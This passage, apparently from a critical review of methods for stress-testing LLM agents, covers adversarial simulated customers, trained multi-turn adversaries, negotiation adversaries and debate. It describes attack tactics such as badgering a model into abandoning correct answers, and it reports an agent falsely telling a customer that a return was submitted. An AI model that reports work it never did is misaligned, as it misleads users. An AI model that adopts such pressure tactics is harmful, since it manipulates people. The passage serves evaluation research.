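| Retail, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Retail, Kimi K2.6 | 0.552 | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.000 |
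| Retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.588 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.112 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Airline, Kimi K2.6 | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.380 | 0.288 | 0.244 | 0.076 |

The paper reports that task completion fell by 70% on average. This is the average relative fall in pass^4 for the three main agents, excluding GPT-5.4-nano on the airline tasks, where its pass^4 was already zero. Across the same eight combinations of agent and task domain, pass@1, the ordinary success rate, fell by about 22%. Both figures are correct, but readers who take "task completion" to mean pass@1 will think the fall was about three times larger than it was. GPT-5.4-nano's pass@1 on the airline tasks rose slightly.

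Any company would want to know about some of these failures. One customer asked Kimi K2.6 to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed from the same order. The agent told the customer several times that it had submitted the return and the refund would go to PayPal. According to the log, it looked up the account and the order but never submitted anything. Another customer chose a black leather chair in exchange for a broken one. GPT-5.4-nano confirmed the choice, then exchanged the broken chair for another of the same model. Both customers would have left the chat believing the task was done, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed either fault.

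A third case is less clear. A customer had booked a restaurant table for Sunday at noon and wanted a train next. The customer's message asked for a time after 16:45 on Monday, "like 17:00-ish", but didn't mention a train, and GPT-5.4-nano moved the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. The agent was at fault, because a careful clerk would have asked what the customer meant. But few people would write that message, and the generator probably produced it because it isn't given the conversation. In the chair conversation, the customer began one message with "chef's knife ready", which makes no sense.

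The researchers had GPT-5.5 summarise the winning instructions, then grouped the summaries into eight families of tactics. The most widespread was staged disclosure, where the customer holds back a fact until a certain point. It appeared in 48% of the MultiWOZ instructions and 34% of the τ-bench ones. In half of the MultiWOZ instructions, the customer referred back to earlier facts instead of repeating them (as in "the same number of people as for dinner"). In 36%, the customer asked for an option by rank or relation, such as the latest train that still arrives by six. Neither tactic appeared on τ-bench, where 18% of the instructions had the customer juggle several items or orders and 14% had the customer hesitate or change course just before confirming. These percentages describe what the planner was instructed to do. They don't show which tactic caused which failure, and nobody removed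 the tactics one at a time to find out.

### How much of the drop comes from the search

Sharma and colleagues also tested the four hand-written customers from Shim and colleagues, which did surprisingly well compared with StressSim. On MultiWOZ, the customer who makes unavailable requests was far more damaging than StressSim, cutting pass^4 to 0.044 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.208 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.160 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper attributes this to customers who strayed from their goals, since only 80% and 84% of the first attempts with GPT-5.4-nano and Kimi K2.6 were valid. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini 3.8 Flash, where 98% were valid, and the researchers had discarded the invalid conversations anyway. Measured by pass@1, at least one hand-written customer did more damage than StressSim in six of the nine combinations of agent and task set. StressSim was clearly the most damaging with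 the two stronger agents on retail tasks and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on airline tasks.

The comparison may also depend heavily on how the hand-written customers are implemented. Unavailable requests lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on MultiWOZ by about three points in the original experiments, but lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 38 here. Both the agent and customer models differed between the two sets of experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

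Each instruction is tried in only one conversation during the search, so the winner may simply be the one in use when the agent happened to fail. An agent with an 80% success rate has a 99% chance of failing at least one of 20 conversations, even if every customer is equally easy. Five fresh trials would reveal this, but the paper does not say whether the final five are all fresh or include the conversation that won the search. For the same agent, five fresh trials give an expected pass^4 of 0.41. If one of the five is a failure carried over from the search, the expected value drops to 0.08, even though the customer is no harder.

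Each instruction was used in only one search conversation, so at most one of its five trials can be a failure carried over from the search. One guaranteed failure in five lowers the expected pass@1 by a fifth. On the retail tasks, pass@1 fell by 51% for Kimi K2.6, 35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and carried-over failures could not plausibly account for all of that. On MultiWOZ, pass@1 fell by between 9% and 21%, which carried-over failures could plausibly explain.

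The paper does not test the same three-part customer with its starting instructions, before any search, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the search and how much from a customer whose messages are written blind. Results at different search budgets provide partial evidence. On retail tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, pass^4 was 0.168 after a search of 10 conversations and 0.100 after 20. Doubling the budget again to 40 did not lower pass^4 further, though pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568.

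The validity judge agreed fairly well with two people who labelled 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had rejected. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.68 and 0.84 between the judge and each person, and 0.84 between the two people. Sharma and colleagues say that the judge errs on the side of rejecting conversations, which is the safer direction. That is true of its check on whether the customer supplied the facts, where it caught every conversation that either person marked as deficient. For validity overall, however, the published rates imply that the judge accepted 51 conversations, of which one person considered five invalid and the other three. An error rate of 6% to 10% is tolerable when pass@1 drops by 20 points, but not when it drops by eight. The sample was also drawn from all conversations rather than from the accepted failures, where invalid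 ones are likely to be more common.

Some recorded failures have other causes that are not the agent's fault. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench, besides comparing databases, checks the agent's messages for required information by searching for exact strings. Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found errors in the tasks and scoring of this version. An agent fails a faulty task with every customer, so such tasks lower the scores in both columns without widening the gap between them.

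All the agents ran at low reasoning effort to save money. A model that spends longer checking its work might well notice that it never submitted the return, so the results don't show how well these models can do at higher effort.

### Whether difficulties transfer between agents

Sharma and colleagues also took the instructions tuned on one agent and used them, task by task, on another. All of these tests used the retail tasks.

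| Agent tested | Customer tuned on | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none (standard) | 0.588 | 0.320 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.456 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.384 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none (standard) | 0.480 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.488 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.524 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.332 | 0.112 |

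Instructions tuned on the two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol compared with the standard customer, which provides an accidental control. The search had made these customers difficult for the smaller models, and they had the same three parts and the same blind generator, so the design of the customer does not by itself explain the fall to 0.112. Either the search found something specific to GPT-5.6 Sol, or carried-over failures exaggerate the fall, or both.

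The fall in pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.184 is only suggestive evidence of partial transfer from GPT-5.4-nano to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because with 50 tasks a pass^4 near 0.3 has a standard error of up to 0.07.

If difficulties are this specific, a saved collection of hard conversations becomes outdated when the developer changes the model, and the search has to run again for every release. StressSim's scores are also a poor way to rank agents, because each agent faced customers tuned to its own weaknesses. A fair ranking would need to test every agent with the same customers.

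### Branching from the middle of a conversation

Much of the computation in a search goes into repeating the routine opening of a conversation, in which the customer gives a name and the agent looks up the account. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a method from IBM that avoids this repetition. DIVERT saves the full state of the conversation and the database before every customer message. After an ordinary conversation ends, a language model picks the customer message whose replacement would most change what the agent does and writes three alternatives. DIVERT chooses the alternative least similar to the original and resumes the conversation from the state saved before that message.

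On the 50 airline tasks, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, six full conversations per task used 1.1 million tokens and exposed at least one failure in 40 tasks. Two full conversations and four branches per task used 1.0 million tokens and exposed failures in 43. The researchers also added the method's parts one at a time, averaging over three service domains, and found that most of the gain in failures per token came from saving tokens by restarting conversations from the middle. Ordinary testing found 13.6 failures per 100,000 agent tokens and exposed failures in 78 tasks. Restarting from the middle, with the customer continuing naturally, raised the rate to 15.1 but exposed failures in only 75 tasks. Adding deliberately different customer messages and picking the most unusual raised the rate to 16.2 and the number of tasks to 81, three more than ordinary testing.

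DIVERT also has no filter for validity. In a later check, an LLM judge found that 25% of the branched messages missed the customer's intended purpose, compared with 28% of the original simulator's. Branching doesn't make this worse, but both figures are high, and failures in those conversations still count. In the paper's own example, a customer without proof of insurance wants to cancel a flight. In the branch, the customer gives an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight although the airline's record shows no insurance. The agent broke the company's rules, but the customer was now making a false claim, so the conversation tested the agent's safeguards rather than its service.

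### Training the adversary's weights

A tester with enough graphics processors can train the adversary by reinforcement learning while the target stays frozen. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) did this for single prompts and elicited the specified behaviour more than 80% of the time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, extended this approach to conversations with a method called EMBER. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the adversary, using a variant of GRPO. The adversary and the target take turns, and the training updates apply only to the adversary's words.

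One of their tasks starts after the target has answered a factual question correctly. The adversary earns a reward if it gets the target to say it made a mistake. In one example, Qwen3-8B had correctly named Novak Djokovic as the 2021 Australian Open champion. The adversary claimed to have checked three sources, then accused the model of lying. On the second attempt, the model apologised and said Alexander Zverev had won.

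Against five targets, the trained adversary succeeded in 45% of cases on average, counting the better of its one-message and two-message versions for each target. The same small model, prompted but not trained, succeeded in about 2%. Fixed test questions published in February 2024 still made the oldest target fail 21% of the time but almost never made the other four fail. These results support the case for adapting to the target. A second task, where the target should remember something like a dietary restriction, does not support it, since the trained adversary succeeded 19% of the time and the fixed questions 25%. The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that static tests found few or no failures. However, the second task had only 20 cases.

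Neither StressSim nor EMBER needs access to the target's weights. EMBER takes a few thousand queries per behaviour, and StressSim also takes a few thousand for a set of 50 tasks, since it runs 1,000 conversations with several replies in each. The methods differ in the extra hardware they need and in what they produce. StressSim produces a separate instruction for each task, while EMBER produces a model that can write new attacks and generalises to some extent. Huang and colleagues trained their main adversaries on the same 73 questions that they tested them on, but an adversary trained on just one question still succeeded in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied widely depending on the question.

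Training an adversary's weights makes its attacks less varied. EMBER's adversaries tended to settle on a single trick. For factual questions, the trick was to interrupt with "Wait a minute" and insist that the answer was wrong, which worked 51.6% of the time. GRPO encourages this because a phrase that beats its group's average appears more often in the next group, until the adversary hardly tries anything else. A developer therefore learns about only one of the system's weaknesses. StressSim avoids settling on one trick for all tasks by starting afresh on each. Huang and colleagues found that training several adversaries on different questions had a similar effect.

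Service conversations pose two further problems. First, a simulated customer returning a product must stay in role for much longer than EMBER's adversaries, which usually lasted two messages before they began writing like assistants. In one set of tests, their success fell as the number of messages rose from one to three. Second, a customer can often decide the outcome alone. *SEAD* (2026), which trains a service agent with GRPO, reports that when the simulated customer was trained too, it accepted or refused regardless of how the agent behaved, so only the agent was trained. τ-bench's database check prevents this, but the customer can still make the agent fail by withholding facts.

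For a service agent, prompt search currently looks like the safer choice, and weight training suits short, clearly defined behaviours that a program can check. This judgement is based on separate experiments with different targets, because none of these papers ran both methods on the same service agent with the same budget.

### Automated testers against human testers

Outperforming a bland simulator is a weak test, and a developer may care more about whether an automated adversary finds what human testers would find. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) compares an automated tester, ATA, with human testers on a travel planner and an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles. ATA needs far more access than StressSim does. It reads the agent's source code, interviews the developer and searches the web for known problems with similar systems, then lists likely weaknesses. For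 each weakness, it invents three personas in turn, talks to the agent as each of them and has an LLM judge give each conversation a score s from 1 to 10, where 10 is best for the agent.

The difficulty d of the next conversation depends on these scores. Each past conversation suggests a new level

$$q = d + 3\left(2\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{s-5.5}{2}\right)-1\right)$$

limited to the range from 1 to 10, where σ is the same squashing function as in DPO. ATA then averages the suggestions, giving each the weight e^(−|s−5.5|/3), so that conversations which were neither too easy nor hopeless count most. The first conversation has a difficulty of 5.5. If the agent scores 8, the next has a difficulty of 7.2. If it then scores 4, the second suggestion is 6.1, and the weighted average sets the third conversation at 6.5.

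Ten professional annotators tested the same agents, with three personas each and the same scoring rubrics. They and ATA found that the travel planner handled constraints poorly and that the article writer had trouble with sources. Only the annotators noticed problems with tone, which five raised for the travel planner and three for the article writer. Seven complained that the travel planner lost track of earlier information, but ATA gave it a fairly good score of 7.2 for keeping track of it.

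ATA's results for the travel planner don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it found more diverse and more severe failures than the annotators. ATA tested five kinds of situation that no annotator had raised, but the agent passed four of them, including contradictory demands and nonsensical input, with scores between 8.2 and 8.9. Only its handling of unsafe or illegal requests, at 5.8, looks like a weakness. The results for the article writer are better evidence, because it scored 3.5 on contradictory constraints, which no annotator had mentioned. For both agents, the same model invented the conversations and judged them, so ATA may overlook faults that language models share.

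ATA was clearly faster than the annotators. A run took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, mostly because of scheduling, and cost about $1,600 in wages for the two agents. Komoravolu and Mrini put the cost of a run at about $3, but this doesn't match their own numbers. At the prices they list per thousand tokens, a run would cost at least $68. If they meant per million tokens, it would cost less than 20 cents. All three amounts are small compared with the wages.

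A version of ATA without the code analysis and web search covered fewer kinds of weakness, and its scores were more erratic. It gave the article writer 1.7 for its use of sources, where the full version gave 6.0. Yet this weaker version was the only tester, human or automated, to report that the travel planner invented availability and prices. A developer who runs such a tool once and fixes everything it reports could still miss a fault this serious.

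## Building an opponent that bargains

Unlike a partner in a service conversation, an opponent in a negotiation may bluff and withhold information, so the tester's main decision is what to reward the opponent for.

### One pile of objects, several rewards

In Deal or No Deal, two players chat about how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pile. When one player ends the talks, both write down the agreed split. If their versions conflict, or they give up, both score zero.

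*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a negotiation over one book, three hats and one ball. The agent valued the book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 5. Its human partner valued only the book, at 10.

| Outcome | Agent's points | Human's points | Total | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Agent takes the book and hats, human takes the ball | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
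| Human takes the book, agent takes the rest | 8 | 10 | 18 | −2 |
| Human takes the book and one hat, agent takes the rest | 7 | 10 | 17 | −3 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players' combined score ranges from 0 to 18, so this is a general-sum game. Both players gain by moving from no deal to the 8–10 split. The players in the printed conversation settled on 7–10 instead, because the human ended up with a hat they valued at zero.

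An agent rewarded for its own points prefers the 8–10 split to everything except taking the whole pile. An agent rewarded for beating its opponent ranks outcomes by the last column, where the same split falls below no deal because the human earns ten points to the agent's eight. The human has no reason to accept a deal without the book, so the second agent and the human will never agree.

Rewarding the lead also makes the game zero-sum, but the guarantee that self-play offers in such games is useless here, because refusing every deal is an equilibrium strategy. A player who always refuses has a lead of exactly zero, and neither player can be sure of doing better, because the opponent can refuse too.

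### The 2017 negotiator

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *Deal or No Deal?* and collected 5,808 conversations between paid online workers. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

They then improved it with reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitation model. When both sides learned, the language drifted away from English that people would use. Even a single learner can drift, so after every four reinforcement-learning updates they made one supervised update on the human conversations.

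The reward was the learner's own points. If a conversation of T words earned r points and the recent average was μ, the learner's word at position t received the credit

$$0.95^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

If a negotiation earns 8 points and the average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word 20 places earlier gets 0.72. GRPO would give both words the same credit.

Lewis and colleagues also tried look-ahead. At each turn, the model wrote ten candidate messages, played out the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. The table gives the negotiator's average points, then its partner's, counting failed talks as zero.

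| Negotiator | Points against the imitation model | Deals | Points against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v. 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 v. 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 v. 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 v. 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their reinforcement-learning agents outperformed the supervised ones in negotiations with humans, but for this version that is true only of talks that ended in a deal, where it scored 6.4 points and the supervised imitation model scored 6.2. The version with both methods outscored its human partners but earned slightly fewer points than the imitation model, which had lost to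 its human partners by more than a point.

The trained negotiators tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model gave in, while many people preferred to take zero points rather than agree. Chawla and colleagues blame the training data for the model's concessions. About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, so a model that imitates them seldom learns to refuse. In one of their examples, the imitation model accepts a split that gives it no points.

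Some of the tactics were cleverer, such as feigning interest in an item in order to concede it later, which nobody had programmed the negotiator to do. In one conversation, four books and a ball were worth nothing to the negotiator, but it opened by asking for everything except the ball. It then "conceded" the books, kept the two hats and scored 10.

### Attacking the negotiator

Two years later, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) built adversaries for this negotiator in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*. They knew of no earlier adversarial agent, as opposed to an adversarial sentence, designed for an interactive dialogue system. They defined robustness as performance against the worst feasible partner and rewarded the adversary with its own score minus the target's.

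That reward encourages the adversary never to agree, as the worked example shows. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a rule that when the talks end, the target writes down what it is taking and the adversary automatically claims everything else. Every conversation therefore produces a deal.

One black-box adversary, which could not see the target's weights, was trained with reinforcement learning. A second black-box method reused sentences that had worked in other conversations, but it mostly failed because the items and their values had changed.

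The white-box adversaries have access to the target's weights. The "reactive" attack changes two words in an ordinary sentence to push the target's network towards a split that leaves the adversary ahead. It blanks out each word in turn to find the one whose removal helps most, then tries every word in the vocabulary in its place. It keeps a replacement only if it also makes the target end the talks at once. The "preemptive" attack instead tries to make the target lower its demand in its next reply, after which the adversary ends the talks. The strongest attack tries both methods each turn and speaks normally until one works.

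The table shows the adversary's average lead over each of three targets: the imitation model, the negotiator trained by reinforcement learning, and the same negotiator after adversarial retraining. In the first row, an ordinary reinforcement-learning negotiator replaces the adversary.

| Partner | Imitation model | Trained negotiator | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiator | 2.68 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
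| Reused sentences | −0.13 | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Black-box adversary | 4.25 | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Reactive | 5.40 | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Preemptive | 2.81 | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Reactive, preemptive or wait | 5.83 | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Reactive, preemptive or reused sentence | 5.62 | 5.70 | 3.93 |

The adversaries exposed a weakness that had not shown up in ordinary play. The trained negotiator drew with a copy of itself, 5.00 to 5.05, but lost to the black-box adversary by 2.32 points and to the strongest white-box adversary by 5.78. The abstract describes a larger change, from an advantage of 2.68 to −5.76, but the 2.68 is the negotiator's lead over the weaker imitation model. The near-zero margin against its own copy is the fairer starting point.

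The rule that forces a deal makes the scores harder to compare. The target averaged 4.79 points under the black-box attack and 5.00 with its copy, but 24% of the talks with the copy failed and scored zero. Counting only deals, the target's average fell from about 6.5 points with the copy to 4.8 under the attack.

The rule also lets the adversary win through misunderstandings. In one conversation about a book, four hats and a ball, the adversary wrote "take book you get rest", which most people would take to mean that it wanted the book. The target answered "deal" and claimed only the book, worth 2 points to it, and the adversary collected the hats and the ball for 9. If the adversary had claimed the book, as its message suggested, the two claims would have conflicted and both players would have scored zero. The target's misreading is a real fault, but the adversary scored 9 points only because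 it could fit its claim to the target's.

### How much the retraining recovered

For the retraining, Cheng and colleagues co-trained the negotiator and the black-box adversary, updating them in turn. With θ for the negotiator's weights and φ for the adversary's, they were looking for

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\left(S_{\text{adversary}} - S_{\text{negotiator}}\right)$$

The negotiator improved most against the attack it had trained with, turning the adversary's lead of 2.32 points into a deficit of 1.80. It also improved against attacks it hadn't trained with, though very unevenly. The adversary's lead fell by 2.54 points with the preemptive attack and 1.80 with the strongest attack, but only 0.43 with the reactive attack. Across all six attacks, it fell by an average of 2.0 points (the abstract gives an improvement of 1.5).

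Cheng and colleagues suggest that the retrained negotiator could probably detect that the white-box sentences were slightly unnatural. The reactive attack is evidence against this, because it also produced unnatural lines, such as "i need the balls and fine book", and still worked nearly as well after the negotiator was retrained.

The result against the black-box adversary is also less certain. That adversary still outscored the retrained negotiator in 63% of conversations, so it must have lost heavily in the others to score lower on average. The paper doesn't say whether the adversary was retrained against the new negotiator for this final test. If it wasn't, retraining it might expose a new weakness. The white-box attacks do adapt, since they use the target's current weights to search for each sentence, and they show that much of the vulnerability remained.

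After retraining, the negotiator reached deals with the ordinary negotiator in 92% of talks, up from 76%, and its own score rose from 5.00 to 6.64. However, Cheng and colleagues did not train another copy for the same time without an adversary, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. They also didn't test the retrained negotiator with people.

### Selfish and fair bargainers

Chawla and colleagues approached the same negotiator from the other direction. They wanted one that people would make deals with, and varied both its reward and its training partner. The reward came from a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 to describe how people react to unequal outcomes. If the agent scores x and its partner scores y, the reward is

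$$U = x - a\max(0,\,y-x) - b\max(0,\,x-y)$$

A selfish agent has a = b = 0 and cares only about its own points. A fair agent has a = b = 0.75 and loses three-quarters of a point for every point of difference in either direction. In the worked example, the 8–10 split gives a fair agent 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, while taking everything gives it 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. A selfish agent prefers taking everything, because 10 points is more than 8.

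Each agent trained with one of three frozen partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent. Both sides scored zero if a negotiation reached 20 messages. After training, each agent negotiated with about 100 people.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
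| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

The training partner mattered much more for the selfish agents. An agent that practises on a partner who gives in easily learns to demand everything, and people then walk away from it. If it demands everything from a selfish partner, the partner holds out until the 20-message limit and the agent scores zero, so it learns to give up an item, such as a hat, to get a deal. The agent that practised on a selfish partner failed to reach a deal with people half as often as the one that practised on the imitation model.

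This is encouraging evidence that training with a tougher partner, even a frozen one, helps when agents negotiate with people. Most of the benefit went to the people, though, who earned 1.5 points more, and the agents' own scores did not differ significantly. The selfish partner was also not strictly an adversary, because nobody had optimised it against this learner. Chawla and colleagues tried training with a partner that kept changing, but the training became unstable.

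### Cooperation, competition and both at once

Whether self-play teaches useful bargaining also depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied this with a single number. A player who scores x while its partner scores y receives

$$R = x + \lambda y$$

Each player tries to maximize the combined points when λ = 1, to maximize its own points when λ = 0, and to beat the other player when λ = −1.

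They used GPT-3.5 and a simpler method than the earlier researchers. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the current model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the conversations that scored above average. In the main experiments, the model saw no human negotiations beforehand.

When each player played for its own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In the cooperative version, where a pair can earn at most 19, scores with people rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 and then began to decline. The model could still talk to people even though both copies were changing throughout. Lewis and colleagues' small networks had lost that ability under the same conditions, which suggests that a stronger language model is better at keeping it, at least for ten rounds.

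The improvement came mostly from reaching more deals, not from bargaining better. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items and submitted claims that contradicted what it had just agreed to, so only 13% of its talks with people under the own-points reward produced a deal. After training, 77% did. When Liao and colleagues counted only the talks that ended in a deal, scores with people no longer rose with further rounds of training. In half of these games, one player could still have earned more without the other earning less.

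The model reached a similar level with less self-play when it started from human examples. After fine-tuning on 300 human games, it scored 4.8 with people. Two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly.

Training with λ = −1 failed. So few games earned a positive score that the researchers also kept zero-score games that ended in a valid deal. The model then learned to submit its opponent's share instead of its own. In the worked example, the players agree that the human gets the book and the model gets three hats and a ball, but the model submits "one book". If the opponent is a copy of the model, it also reverses its claim and submits three hats and a ball, so the claims are compatible and the deal counts. A person would submit "one book" as well, and the deal would fail. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95% of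 the time. The passenger and driver bots that settled on "opposite day" had the same problem, although their interests were fully aligned.

### Learning from the final price

Newer work trains much larger language models on outcomes that a program can check, so no LLM judge has to decide who negotiated well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B to haggle over Amazon products. The seller was a frozen copy of the original model. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on price P, the buyer's reward is

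$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

The buyer earns a reward of zero if the talks end without a deal. An offer above the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1. If the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any deal would earn a negative reward, so the buyer should leave. A program also intercepts the seller's attempts to sell below cost, so the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70, a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then jumped to $56, for a reward of zero. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and closed at $30 after bluffing that it could go no higher. Its reward was 0.79, which is the $26 it saved from its budget divided by the $32.76 between the budget and the seller's cost.

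The buyer trained with GRPO on 64 products at a time, with eight conversations for each. During the first 12 updates it learned to open very low. Between updates 12 and 20, the seller agreed to fewer deals and conversations grew longer. The buyer then raised its opening offers. After about update 30 it lowered them again, but this time the deal rate held steady at around 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to growing skill at persuasion. The buyer may also have learned which phrases made this particular seller give in, and the training curves are consistent with both explanations.

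The table shows the average rewards that the trained buyer, the same model before training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort earned in tests with other sellers.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same seller as in training | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
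| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by nearly half against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell slightly more, so the new seller was harder for both. The trained buyer still earned a higher reward than GPT-5.4, which is good evidence that it had not just learned the quirks of one seller. But its share of successful talks dropped from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's was still 91%, so some of the trained buyer's tactics did not suit the new seller.

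The size of the lead is uncertain because some published figures conflict. Liu and colleagues report both the share of the bargaining room that the buyer captured in successful deals and the average reward over all talks. With the GPT-5.4 seller, both are 0.408, but they can't be equal if a quarter of the talks failed and earned nothing. If the share is correct, the reward should be about 0.31. The same correction would lower the reward with the begging seller from 0.695 to about 0.54. The trained buyer would still be ahead of GPT-5.4 in both cases.

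The three hostile sellers are a weaker test than their names suggest. Each is the training seller with a few extra lines in its prompt, such as an instruction to beg at every turn. They share its weights, so they are not held-out partners, and nobody optimised them to exploit the trained buyer. An adversary like the one Cheng and colleagues trained might find weaknesses that begging and insults don't expose. Liu and colleagues also didn't report any negotiations with people, the setting in which the 2017 negotiator's gains had disappeared.

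The trained buyer is also an effective adversary for the frozen seller. In successful deals, it captured 84% of the gap between the budget and the cost, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. A company testing a sales agent this way would learn that the agent gives away most of its margin to a stubborn buyer. Liu and colleagues did not retrain the seller.

The buyer learned from a reward that came only when the talks ended, but standard fine-tuning methods struggled with such rewards in *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026). The researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly complex conversational games that test reasoning, coordination and modelling of the opponent. Adding rewards for more specific behaviour improved the models significantly over untrained ones. Of the three methods the researchers adapted, DPO consistently gave the largest gains,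 ahead of GRPO and STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful answers.

Price bargaining may be easier to learn because its reward is graded. Eight conversations about the same cologne will usually end at several different prices, which gives GRPO different rewards to compare. In a game that the model can only win or lose, all eight attempts may be losses, and then every advantage is zero. After their competitive training failed, Liao and colleagues also suspected that self-play works best with a continuous reward.

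### Signs of a bad bargaining adversary

Constant refusal is the easiest sign to spot that an adversary isn't bargaining, and the unyielding seller comes close to it. With the ordinary seller, GPT-5.4 earned 0.402 at high reasoning effort and 0.354 without reasoning. With the unyielding seller it earned −0.001 and −0.019, so a real difference between the two buyers shrank from 0.048 to 0.018. A tester can count failed talks in scenarios where a deal would have benefited both sides, and compare the result with the rate for people, which was about 20% in the original Deal or No Deal conversations. Rewarding the adversary for its own points instead of its lead over the other side also helps, because it then gives up reward when it refuses a good deal.

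Drifting language is harder to spot, because each message can look normal while its meaning has changed. Lewis and colleagues measured how well their models predicted human messages, and reinforcement learning made the predictions only slightly worse. That measure would not catch a model that writes fluent English and then claims its opponent's share. A better check is to give the transcript to someone outside the conversation, ask who gets what, and compare the answer with the claims the two players submitted. This would have flagged both the reversed claims and "take book you get rest".

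An adversary may also win only because of one partner's habits, as the 2017 negotiator did by repeating its demands to a model that always gave way. To check for this, the tester can keep the items and values the same, replace the target with a different model or a person, and see whether the adversary keeps its advantage. If it doesn't, the adversary may still have found a fault in the original target that a developer should fix. But it is a poor training partner, because a negotiator that learns to resist one repeated demand has had no practice against a bluff.

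## Training debaters against each other and testing answers under argument

A program can read the result of a negotiation from the price, but a debate needs a judge. Two agents defend opposing answers to a question, a judge who knows less than they do picks one, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game so that people could supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. If p is the probability that the judge picks the first debater, the payoffs are

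$$u_1 = p, \qquad u_2 = 1-p$$

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the same payoffs for a judge that is a program. The two debaters' payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the debaters' incentives. An equilibrium strategy therefore protects a debater against new opponents, but only in front of the same judge. If that judge has a weakness, both debaters can learn to exploit it.

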